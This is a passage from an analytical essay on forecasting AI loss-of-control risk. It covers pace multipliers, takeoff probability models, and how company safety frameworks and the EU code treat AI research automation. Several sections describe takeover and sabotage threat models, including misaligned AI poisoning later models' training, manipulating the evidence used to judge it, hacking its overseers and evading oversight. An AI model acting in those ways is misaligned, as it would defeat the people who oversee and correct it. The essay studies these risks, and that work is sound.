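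This assumes labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it mostly can't, the multiplier is capped. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and it equals one in a Cobb-Douglas function. With an elasticity of one half and equal weights, software progress can at most double its old pace, however large the uplift, and overall progress can't exceed 1.5 times its old pace when software supplies half of it. A doubling at Anthropic caused mainly by AI would be hard to explain with a bottleneck that tight.

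### The rate without AI help

The formula C(T) = C(0) + m × g × T only works if g is the rate of progress without AI help. That rate is getting harder to observe because any recent trend already includes some AI help. Suppose a developer's models improved by 20 points last year and AI had doubled the pace, so the unaided rate was 10 points a year. An estimator who uses 20 as g and doubles it will forecast a 40-point gain for next year, counting the same speed-up twice.

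Counting AI's contribution twice is probably the easiest mistake to make with the multiplier treatment. An estimator can avoid it by measuring g, the baseline rate of progress, from a period before AI contributed much. By Cotra's summary, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does this, comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate from that earlier period. Alternatively, the estimator can extrapolate last year's trend and adjust only for the expected change in m, the multiplier. If m was two last year and will be two next year, the trend needs no correction. A sceptic could fairly say that the multiplier then adds nothing to the forecast, although it still explains why the trend is steep.

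The unaided rate, g, may also change over time. Kwa writes that computing power is tripling every year, which he estimates raises research input by about 1.6 times a year without any help from AI. Progress could therefore speed up considerably while m stays close to one. The extra speed would be just as dangerous, but it counts toward g.

The estimator also cannot assume that m will stay constant. Suppose the labour uplift rises to four and stays there. The pace of software progress doubles at first, then slows towards its old rate as the easy ideas run out. A constant m is a reasonable approximation over a few months, but over several years it requires the uplift to keep rising, which might happen because better models help more. If it does, each gain may speed up the next, and a single multiplier would describe progress poorly.

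### One multiplier or several

So far m has applied equally to every capability. This simplification comes naturally when effective compute is used as a single measure of overall AI progress, but Paleka gives a reason to doubt it.

Paleka argues that companies competing to build the best AI are all trying to automate AI research. Until that effort stops producing gains, they have little reason to automate anything else, except to earn money or attract investment. Research skills therefore get constant attention and should improve fairly steadily. Other skills get less, and companies can automate them quickly once they have automated research. He expects a year or two in which publicly available models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

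He thinks recent history supports this. Between 2019 and 2023, he says, companies trained models on broad internet data and the models' abilities improved across the board, so one multiplier would have been a fair approximation. More recent gains have come from carefully chosen data and simulated tasks, so they are mostly in the skills that companies choose to train.

For a loss-of-control estimate, this suggests a separate rate and multiplier for each capability i:

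C_i(T) = C_i(0) + m_i × g_i × T

Paleka's examples of skills that lag behind are teaching and fiction writing, and he does not discuss dangerous capabilities. Hacking would probably keep pace with research, since both depend heavily on coding. Persuasion or knowledge of weapons might improve more slowly for a time and then jump. A straight line with a multiplier would predict such a jump poorly, because its size can't be reliably estimated from the slope before it.

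Some measurements show uneven progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted unseen data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and not to automated research, so it is only indirect evidence about m. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic covers what Scripps News reports as "well specified tasks", so applying it to deception requires extrapolation.

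The argument has weak points too. Paleka was writing in 2025, when by his account the only competent agents were coding agents, and his case depends on companies keeping their priorities narrow. He also expects reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and error, to eventually generalise somewhat better to tasks that companies don't train for directly. That would bring the separate multipliers closer together.

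If Paleka is right even for a year or two, a low score on a neglected skill is not very reassuring, because it may be low only because nobody has yet tried to improve it. An assessor could check by briefly training a model on that skill and measuring how much the score rises. A large gain would mean that the skill could arrive much sooner than its past trend would imply, whatever value of m the estimator has chosen for other skills.

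## The case for a separate takeoff term

Some researchers think AI-driven research might never settle at the steady pace that a single multiplier describes, because each improvement in AI would speed up the next one. For them the two-branch formula is the natural choice:

Risk = q × R(takeoff) + (1 − q) × R(no takeoff)

Suppose q, the probability of takeoff within the period, is 20%. Suppose also that 30% of takeoffs would end in loss of control, and that the risk without takeoff is 2%. The takeoff term contributes 6% (20% × 30%) and the no-takeoff term contributes 1.6% (80% × 2%), so the total risk is 7.6%.

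The formula holds for any event, so an estimator could just as correctly split the risk by whether the developer moves its headquarters. Splitting by takeoff is useful only if the risk with a takeoff is very different from the risk without one, and the estimator can make a sensible estimate of q.

### Takeoff in two earlier risk models

Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) includes the idea in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) contrasts fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from an initiating event such as a loss of coolant in a reactor. The takeoff formula is a very small event tree, with takeoff as the initiating event.

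The accident in Barrett and Baum's tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. It requires six conditions. The AI gains an advantage over humanity only if superintelligence through takeoff is possible, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and containment fails. It then uses that advantage to cause the catastrophe only if people fail to make its goals safe, it does not make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it.

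Every path to the catastrophe therefore includes a takeoff, so Barrett and Baum's model sets R(no takeoff) to zero. That is reasonable for a model of one type of disaster, and they acknowledged that other AI scenarios could also do great harm. But it is too narrow for a loss-of-control estimate, because Carlsmith's argument concerns serious risks that don't depend on a takeoff. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar gap. Its probability tree starts from the arrival of transformative AI and sets existential risk from AI to zero if that never happens.

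Barrett and Baum also assumed, for the purposes of the paper, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself catastrophic. An estimate of loss of control would therefore include only the first three conditions. It would be at least as high as the estimate from the whole tree, because the other three conditions can only lower the probability.

Anyone who wants to put probabilities into the tree should check its logic first. Barrett and Baum used only true and false values, and they describe containment failure inconsistently. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they use "and" instead, which makes more sense because an AI that takes off but stays contained has not gained power over anyone. If the two failures were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance that containment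 fails would be 75% with "or" and 25% with "and".

In the fault tree, AI research skill is one route to a seed AI. Barrett and Baum call this route the "self-improvement specialist" and, borrowing from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describe it as a system below human level in most respects but with a special talent for coding and AI research. An assessor who averages a list of capabilities might find such a system fairly harmless because most of its scores would be low, but in the fault tree it is one of the ways the disaster begins.

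*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke, Cottier and colleagues, 2022) presents a much larger model, which maps the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk in software that can take probabilities as inputs. The chapter on takeoff first appeared as a post, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021). In it, Martin and Eth consider whether AI that can do nearly all economically relevant mental work would accelerate its own hardware or software until the rate of progress "approaches vertical over a large range", which they call an intelligence explosion. Their answer is an input to the parts of the model that deal with failures, along with estimates of economic growth, sudden jumps in capability, and whether one project or many would have the most powerful systems.

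In this model the risk depends on takeoff without requiring it, which is closer to the two-branch formula. Martin and Eth assume that even without an intelligence explosion, the economy would move to a new, faster steady rate of growth. They note that the agricultural and industrial revolutions, taken alone as precedents, would suggest an economy that doubles in days to weeks. R(no takeoff) therefore has to include the risk from very fast steady progress, not just the risk under business as usual, and a pace multiplier is a natural way to represent that progress.

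### The condition for takeoff

Martin and Eth list three conditions for a takeoff through better software. Improvements must not become too much harder to make as AI gets better, AI must not hit a limit just above human ability, and progress must depend mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. A developer must multiply its cumulative input by 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before it. At r = 1.2, that is about 1.8 times as much.

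If the number of human researchers stays the same, each doubling also takes about 1.8 times as long. Now suppose that AI supplies the research labour. After a doubling of software efficiency, the same computers can do twice as much AI work per hour. The next doubling needs 1.8 times as much research, but the developer gets through it at twice the speed:

Length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

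The ratio is below one when r is above one. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| r | Research needed for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | 53 units |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 units |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter | 6.3 units |
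| 2 | 1.4 times | 29% shorter | 3.3 units |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would therefore take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about nine, times as long as the first. If the first took four months, they would all finish in about three years. No real technology can improve without limit, so the sensible reading is that progress keeps accelerating until one of the assumptions fails.

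At r = 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Ideas get harder to find whether progress slows down or speeds up, so evidence that they are getting harder doesn't rule out a takeoff. A takeoff depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

The derivation makes several assumptions. AI has to supply essentially all of the research labour, because human work that AI can't replace would not double along with the software. Doubling efficiency has to double the useful labour, although a very large number of AI researchers might duplicate each other's work. The returns r have to stay constant, but they would presumably fall as software approached whatever limits exist. The formula also leaves out the time needed to train each new model.

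The most important assumption is probably that the developer has enough computing power for experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas function from the multiplier calculation, if labour has an exponent a and computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling AI labour raises research input only by a factor of 2^a. The ratio of each doubling time to the last becomes 2^(1/r − a), so takeoff requires r to be above 1/a, or above two if labour and experiments matter equally. With equal weights and r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last instead of 11% less time, unless better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need.

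Martin and Eth point out that hardware could also drive a takeoff, since AI could design better chips, which would run more AI researchers, who would improve chips again. They add that software and hardware might set off a takeoff together even if neither could alone. Measurements of r and of the experiment bottleneck are still rough, but anyone estimating q can at least say which of these quantities their value depends on.

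### Why takeoff would change the other terms

The estimator multiplies terms for capability, propensity and safeguards, and a takeoff would probably raise capability and propensity while weakening safeguards. This is a stronger reason for a separate branch than acceleration alone, which a multiplier that grows over time could describe well enough.

In an invented example, the chances without takeoff are 50% that some system could undermine control, 10% that it would try, and 20% that safeguards would fail to stop it, which gives a risk of 1%. With takeoff, the chances are 90%, 30% and 60%, which gives about 16%. If takeoff has a 20% chance, the two-branch formula puts the total risk at 4%. Averaging each factor over the two cases first gives 58%, 14% and 28%, and their product is only 2.3%. This estimate is lower because it ignores that all three chances rise together in the takeoff case.

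Tom Davidson gives practical reasons to expect this in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which he labelled a rough research note. Existing safety procedures might fail if AI progress speeds up. A company would have to rerun its tests more often and would have less time to discover dangers it isn't testing for. Outside overseers might not be able to review decisions quickly enough, and whistleblowers might not have time to speak up.

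The propensities of new models would also be uncertain. Davidson worries that a misaligned AI could subtly poison the development process so that later systems share its aims. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), the researcher Paul Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. A safety result for one model would then be weak evidence about its successor, and the AI reviewer might have the same faults as the model it reviews.

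Barrett and Baum distinguish a soft takeoff, which leaves people room to intervene, from a hard one, which doesn't. In a hard takeoff, safety depends entirely on what the designers built in beforehand. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes the same point about current methods, which mostly consist of testing a system and fixing the problems found. *takes on takeoff* adds that a big jump in capability could defeat techniques in which one AI supervises a slightly smarter one, and could leave little time between a warning incident and disaster.

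But a slower takeoff is safer only if people use the extra time to lower the monthly risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models takeoff as the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of a developer's computing power going to capability research and 5% to safety, this period lasts 18 months. The risk accumulates throughout. If the chance of disaster were a constant 2% a month (an invented figure), an 18-month takeoff would carry a total risk of about 30%, and a three-year takeoff about 52%. In the model, people lower the monthly risk by accumulating safety knowledge.

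The length of the period an estimate covers also matters. If an 18-month takeoff begins halfway through a one-year estimate, most of its danger falls after the year ends, so an estimator who counts only harm within the year will report a low risk just as the situation becomes dangerous. It is better to define q as the chance that a takeoff starts within the period, and then say whether R(takeoff) covers the whole takeoff.

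### Davidson's threshold and warning signs

Davidson's note turns this threat model into a rule for companies. His dangerous-capability threshold is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every year, it would now halve every four months, which over a year is equivalent to having eight times as much training compute. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without extra computing power, but starting from a much more capable system. He thinks AI would need to automate more than 75% of research tasks to reach the threshold, and that progress might become much faster soon afterwards.

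He wants companies to act before they reach the threshold, and he proposes two warning signs. One is that AI has already doubled the pace of software progress. A company would meet this test if it made three years' worth of progress at the old rate within 18 months and AI was plausibly the cause. If AI was very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months would be enough. He recommends measuring the pace every two months.

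The other warning sign is a test of AI on research tasks, in case progress accelerates too suddenly for the first sign to appear in time. For example, a company might set ten tasks and argue that an AI that can't do five of them alone could not speed up progress much. Davidson stresses that the test only needs to be easy enough that any AI capable of tripling the pace of progress would pass it, and doesn't need to measure the speed-up. Paleka's argument implies that such a test is harder to design than it looks, because a model that can't do research independently may still help existing researchers a great deal.

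If either sign appears, Davidson wants the company to pause development unless strong protections are in place. The most important are security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model, controls that prevent misaligned AI from poisoning development, and approval of high-stakes decisions by a responsible outside organisation. He gives somewhat lower priority to a limit on how fast the company may advance, better measurement of software progress, governance that lets the company act against its shareholders' interests, and a commitment to use perhaps twice as much internal computing power to run AI for alignment work as for capability work. He admits that this ratio is somewhat arbitrary.

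The two-branch formula helps distinguish the effects of these protections, which would be hard to tell apart in a single combined score. A pause or a speed limit mainly lowers q, while outside approval and monitoring mainly lower R(takeoff). Security lowers both, because a thief could start a takeoff somewhere else with fewer precautions.

However, the threshold is a pace multiplier. Davidson writes that very rapid software progress without extra computing power "may well never happen", and a company could reach three times the old pace and stay there. He uses the multiplier as a warning sign of a takeoff that nobody can observe directly.

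If Cotra is right that software progress at Anthropic has become 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the company may already be past the first warning sign and near the threshold. The comparison is loose because the METR assessment behind her estimate used a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 instead of 2020–23, and because Davidson wants the faster pace to last long enough to rule out a fluke. Anthropic uses its own threshold for acceleration, not Davidson's.

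### Christiano's estimate

In his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, Christiano said he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, and later headed safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but was speaking for himself. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks the chance of this would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

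His argument for rapid acceleration relies on an analogy with mathematics. According to BetaKit, he argued that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also putting far more effort into automating it.

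The comparison is a reason to take sudden progress seriously, but it is weaker evidence for a takeoff. A takeoff depends on discoveries that make the AI better at finding the next ones, and better theorems don't do that for the AI that proves them. A burst of discoveries in machine learning could also use up the easy ones and slow down.

Christiano gave more specific numbers on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if nobody slows down. He also put the risk of losing control in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

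An estimator can use these figures to work out roughly what R(takeoff) Christiano has in mind. If all the risk came through superintelligence, a 10% total risk and a one-third chance of superintelligence would imply that about 30% of superintelligence cases end in loss of control. But the one-third chance applies only if nobody slows down, and the 10% seems to allow for some caution, so the figure for a full-speed takeoff is probably higher. Christiano told his audience that he has no quantitative model or set of past cases to draw on, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion.

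### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to see a takeoff in current evidence. In Hyperdimensional (2026), he distinguishes two ways a technology can improve itself. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to better versions of itself. Metalworkers used iron to make more and stronger iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

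He accepts METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion, but he sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. The finding concerns "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks. He also points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but that companies have greatly increased the compute they use to run AI for research. Progress that relies on this spending depends on how much capital a company can raise.

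This is a strong objection to treating a doubled pace as proof that takeoff has begun. It weakens the takeoff term less, because the condition on r is the same whoever sets the goals. Suppose people choose the research objectives and AI does everything else. If choosing objectives takes no more human time as the work speeds up, each doubling can still take less time than the last, in which case weak recursion becomes a takeoff. If people have to check every result, their time becomes the bottleneck and the pace of progress levels off.

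Strong recursion could also occur without a takeoff. An AI system might design its successor with no human oversight while each generation took longer than the last. Capabilities would not explode, but people could still lose control of the research process. Ball's distinction is therefore more useful for judging propensity and safeguards than for judging q. Ball also expects that weak recursion could raise capabilities faster over the next year than ever before and make top systems significantly riskier. The branch without takeoff has to include that danger, along with the help he thinks AI gives to monitoring, cybersecurity and alignment research.

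Some sceptics already divide the future in the same way. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will change society gradually, as other technologies have, unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a break. He and Christiano could use the same formula with very different values of q.

### Estimating a probability with no precedent

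Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so q can't be estimated from past cases. Expert surveys are a poor substitute. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of AI matching people at nearly everything, and 80% within 30 years. The median respondent also gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. These answers had hardly changed since 2016 despite major advances in AI, which suggests that they reflect general attitudes more than evidence. The forecasts are also conditional on human-level AI, so an estimator would still have to multiply by the chance of reaching it within the period.

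That multiplication points to a better method, which is to split q into parts that evidence can bear on:

q = P(AI supplies nearly all research labour) × P(progress keeps accelerating, given that it does)

If the factors were 30% and 40%, q would be 12%. Tests and staff reports give some evidence of how close AI is to supplying the labour, and measurements of r and of experiment bottlenecks give some evidence of what would follow. Critics such as the technologist Ramez Naam, whose case appears in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI can automate only short stretches of research and that diminishing returns will slow the process. These points bear on the first and second factors respectively, so the two sides can at least identify which number they disagree about.

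R(takeoff) is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how well safeguards work against systems that nobody has built. In the example with risks of 1% and about 16%, increasing q from 5% to 40% raises the total from 1.8% to 7.1%. Increasing R(takeoff) from 5% to 50% with q at 20% raises the total from 1.8% to 10.8%. A single figure would imply far more knowledge than anyone has, so an estimator should publish the range.

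Defenders of the takeoff term can reply that the other treatments also assume a value for q. Leaving takeoff out sets q to zero. Folding it into the multiplier keeps q but hides it, so readers can't dispute it. This seems right to me as an argument for openness, though q is still a guess even when it is stated explicitly.

### Where fast progress becomes takeoff

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Bostrom measures it as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson focused on the period before that, from AI that is below human level but hugely influential to AI that matches people. Christiano once used economic output, calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, according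 to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yet Martin and Eth list him among those who expect an intelligence explosion, so a takeoff that is slow by his test could easily be a takeoff in the sense that matters for q.

The condition r > 1 sharply separates progress that keeps accelerating from progress that doesn't, but nobody could tell during the first year whether it held. Suppose AI supplies all the research labour and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. The table gives the total number of doublings at each point.

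| r | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 9.2 |

After one year, the takeoff at r = 1.2 is less than half a doubling ahead of steady progress. Over a period that short, the length of the first doubling matters much more than whether r is slightly above or below one. The gap becomes large in the second year. This is a good reason to leave the takeoff term out of a one-year estimate that starts before full automation, and to include it in a longer one.

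An estimator can also choose an observable line, such as Davidson's tripling of software progress or the milestones in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Any such line is partly arbitrary, and a developer just below it may be nearly as dangerous as one just above. It makes most sense to put the line where the other terms change, for example where a company starts building its next model before it has finished testing the last one. That point varies between companies because it depends on how quickly they test their models as well as how quickly they improve them.

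If one line is too crude, the estimator can use several branches, such as progress at its present pace, double that pace and five times that pace, each with its own propensity and safeguard terms. With enough branches, this becomes an uncertain multiplier that affects every part of the estimate. The estimator then has to check that the multiplier in the lower branches excludes the fastest scenarios. A forecaster who says that AI will triple the pace on average may already be including a small chance of an explosion, and a separate takeoff branch would count that chance again.

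## How safety frameworks and the EU code treat it

Companies had to decide how to treat research automation before researchers had settled any of these questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that names the capabilities the company watches for and the precautions it plans to take when a model reaches a given level. Companies can also voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. All four documents have an entry for AI research, but the entries measure different things.

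| Document | Entry | Treatment it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first route | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | List |
| Anthropic, second route | AI capabilities improve at double the old rate, plausibly because of automation, and seem likely to speed up further | Multiplier, with a hint of takeoff |
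| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), High level | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | List, measured as labour uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical level | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Takeoff |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), acceleration level | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Multiplier |
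| Google DeepMind, automation level | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | List |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Automating AI research, among the model capabilities that can contribute to serious risks | List, with no set level |

These labels describe what each entry measures, but in practice every company threshold is a yes-or-no test. Crossing one triggers precautions without changing any other risk estimate. For example, Anthropic could conclude that the pace of AI progress had doubled and leave its biological weapons rating unchanged.

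### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has four rows of thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns "automated R&D in key domains". Those domains include energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. It gives three reasons. AI research probably suits the strengths of current systems, and skill at it is easier to assess than skill in the other fields. The third reason is the multiplier argument, that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats in the policy "develop very quickly".

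The first route to the threshold is a test of what models can do. The second, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help.
- The new rate is also double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
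- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute would grow about 81 times. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of software progress in one. That is the top of the range Cotra reached when she worked back from a doubling.

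Anthropic tightened this definition in April because readers had noticed that the old wording could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. The two differ greatly, as the earlier multiplier table shows, so an estimator who took the old wording to mean productivity would have set the threshold much too low.

Buying more computing power raises a company's baseline, which is the rate of progress it would expect without AI help. If the extra computing power alone would make progress one and a half times as fast as before, the company must reach three times its old pace to meet the threshold of double the baseline. That is sensible if the purpose is to detect automation. But the company's safety staff have to keep up with the total pace, and they would be nearly as stretched just below the threshold as just above it.

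The last condition includes part of the takeoff treatment. A company that doubled its pace and then stayed there would face an adaptation lag but might not meet the definition. The condition is also the hardest to check, because it requires judging whether the gains compound. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI cannot yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model, but that development could speed up further by default. If METR is right, the first route is still some way off, and the last condition of the second route may already hold.

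### How far apart the companies' lines are

OpenAI's High level is near the start of the scale. Giving every researcher an engineer as an assistant roughly doubles the technical staff, so the labour uplift would be around two at most and overall progress perhaps 1.2 times as fast. The Critical level is near the other end, since a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time is a pace multiplier of about five. If software and compute contribute equally to progress, that would require software progress nine times as fast and a labour uplift of 81.

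The figure of 81 depends on the assumption of equal shares, which may fit a generation of reasoning models badly. Even so, Anthropic's threshold of double the pace falls between OpenAI's two levels, probably much nearer the lower one. Davidson's proposed threshold, a tripling of software progress, is close to Anthropic's once converted to overall pace. Google DeepMind gives no number in the version summarised above, so two assessors there could disagree about whether "substantially" faster means 1.5 times or three times the pace.

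OpenAI's other route to Critical, the superhuman research agent, has the same problem. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, objects that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain how a superhuman research scientist would differ. The objection is fair, because a precise number for the pace doesn't help much if the company can also decide whether a model is Critical by judging an agent against an undefined standard.

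### What crossing a line triggers

The policies define capability thresholds much more clearly than they define what a developer must do when a model reaches one. Under OpenAI's general rule, it does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model still in development reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. The difference between these rules matters a great deal for self-improvement, because a research agent can speed up its developer's work without being released.

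The forum critique argues that OpenAI never specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. It also notes that in GPT-5.5's system card (the safety document accompanying the model), self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators. Three outside organisations tested the model's hacking skills, and two tested its knowledge of biology.

In August 2026, OpenAI was still applying its framework, but to hacking risks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, which are the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It adds that "rapid progress in our internal research" made the work more urgent. The pace of research therefore influenced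 the decision by adding to a general sense of urgency, while the formal threshold involved was the one for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's own plan, one of two parts of its response, includes ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers, alignment assessments that cover models' internals as well as their behaviour, and better testing of its deployment safeguards. The company also wants an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Several of these measures address the process risks that Clymer and colleagues described, such as agents tampering with the models they help to build.

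The second part is a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. A developer past the line should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not let even teams backed by powerful states, or malicious employees up to and including the chief executive, do much more harm. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that stopped alone might hand the lead to less careful developers.

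Crossing the line does bind Anthropic in two narrower ways. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and any risk report that covers such a model must go to an outside reviewer if the public version omits important information. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, which few companies in a close race would ever have. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead.

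Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels. In 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical levels for advanced research skills. The EU code requires the companies that sign it to define their own risk tiers, decide how much risk they will accept, and hold back or restrict a model whose risk is too high.

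### Beside the loss-of-control judgement or inside it

In Anthropic's policy, the row closest to loss of control is on misaligned systems. It covers AI that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, which could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge them. This danger is also indirect, but it comes from tampering rather than speed.

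Anthropic rates misalignment separately from research automation. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" and kept its automated research rating at "low", but with less confidence. METR also reviewed the two sections separately. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. The review of the research section, published 16 days later, drew on extensive non-public data beyond that report. The two verdicts therefore differ in depth, and Anthropic's policy calls for an overall risk assessment but has no formula for combining them.

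The industry recommendations connect the two rows. Under them, a developer whose models pass the research threshold should make a stronger case that its models are not misaligned, because AI may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be capable of manipulating the evidence. In the basic formula, research automation raises the standard of proof for propensity and safeguards but does not change the capability term, even though Anthropic says it tracks research automation because other capabilities would arrive sooner.

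In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves hacking out of its core threats, but accepts that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. The omission is more serious for a loss-of-control estimate, because hacking is among the most direct ways for a system to undermine its overseers. Hacking ability also probably improves alongside research skill, so automating AI research would bring it forward.

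OpenAI covers self-improvement and loss of control in different documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement, and its stated reasons include the danger that new capabilities and risks will appear faster than the company can oversee them, including risks to human control of the system itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none for self-improvement. Anyone using the second document would have to count research automation under loss of control or leave it out.

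The EU code goes furthest in treating AI research automation as part of loss-of-control risk. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the code's description of it includes AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. The code also lists automating AI research among the capabilities that can be a source of risk, alongside evading oversight and self-replication. This list treatment has the weakness described earlier, because the code doesn't set how much weight the entry should get. But under the code, companies also estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. A pace multiplier would fit into that forecast, and a company that ignored AI's help with its own research would probably give dates that are too late.

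Google DeepMind takes an intermediate approach. It has separate levels for models that might be able to undermine human control through deceptive reasoning. Since 2025 it has also treated its AI research levels as a source of misalignment risk, because models at those levels could act without direction while working on the company's own AI. This reason concerns the models' access to that work, so it would apply even if research got no faster.

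### Anthropic's threshold in practice

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff's use of the model, and METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

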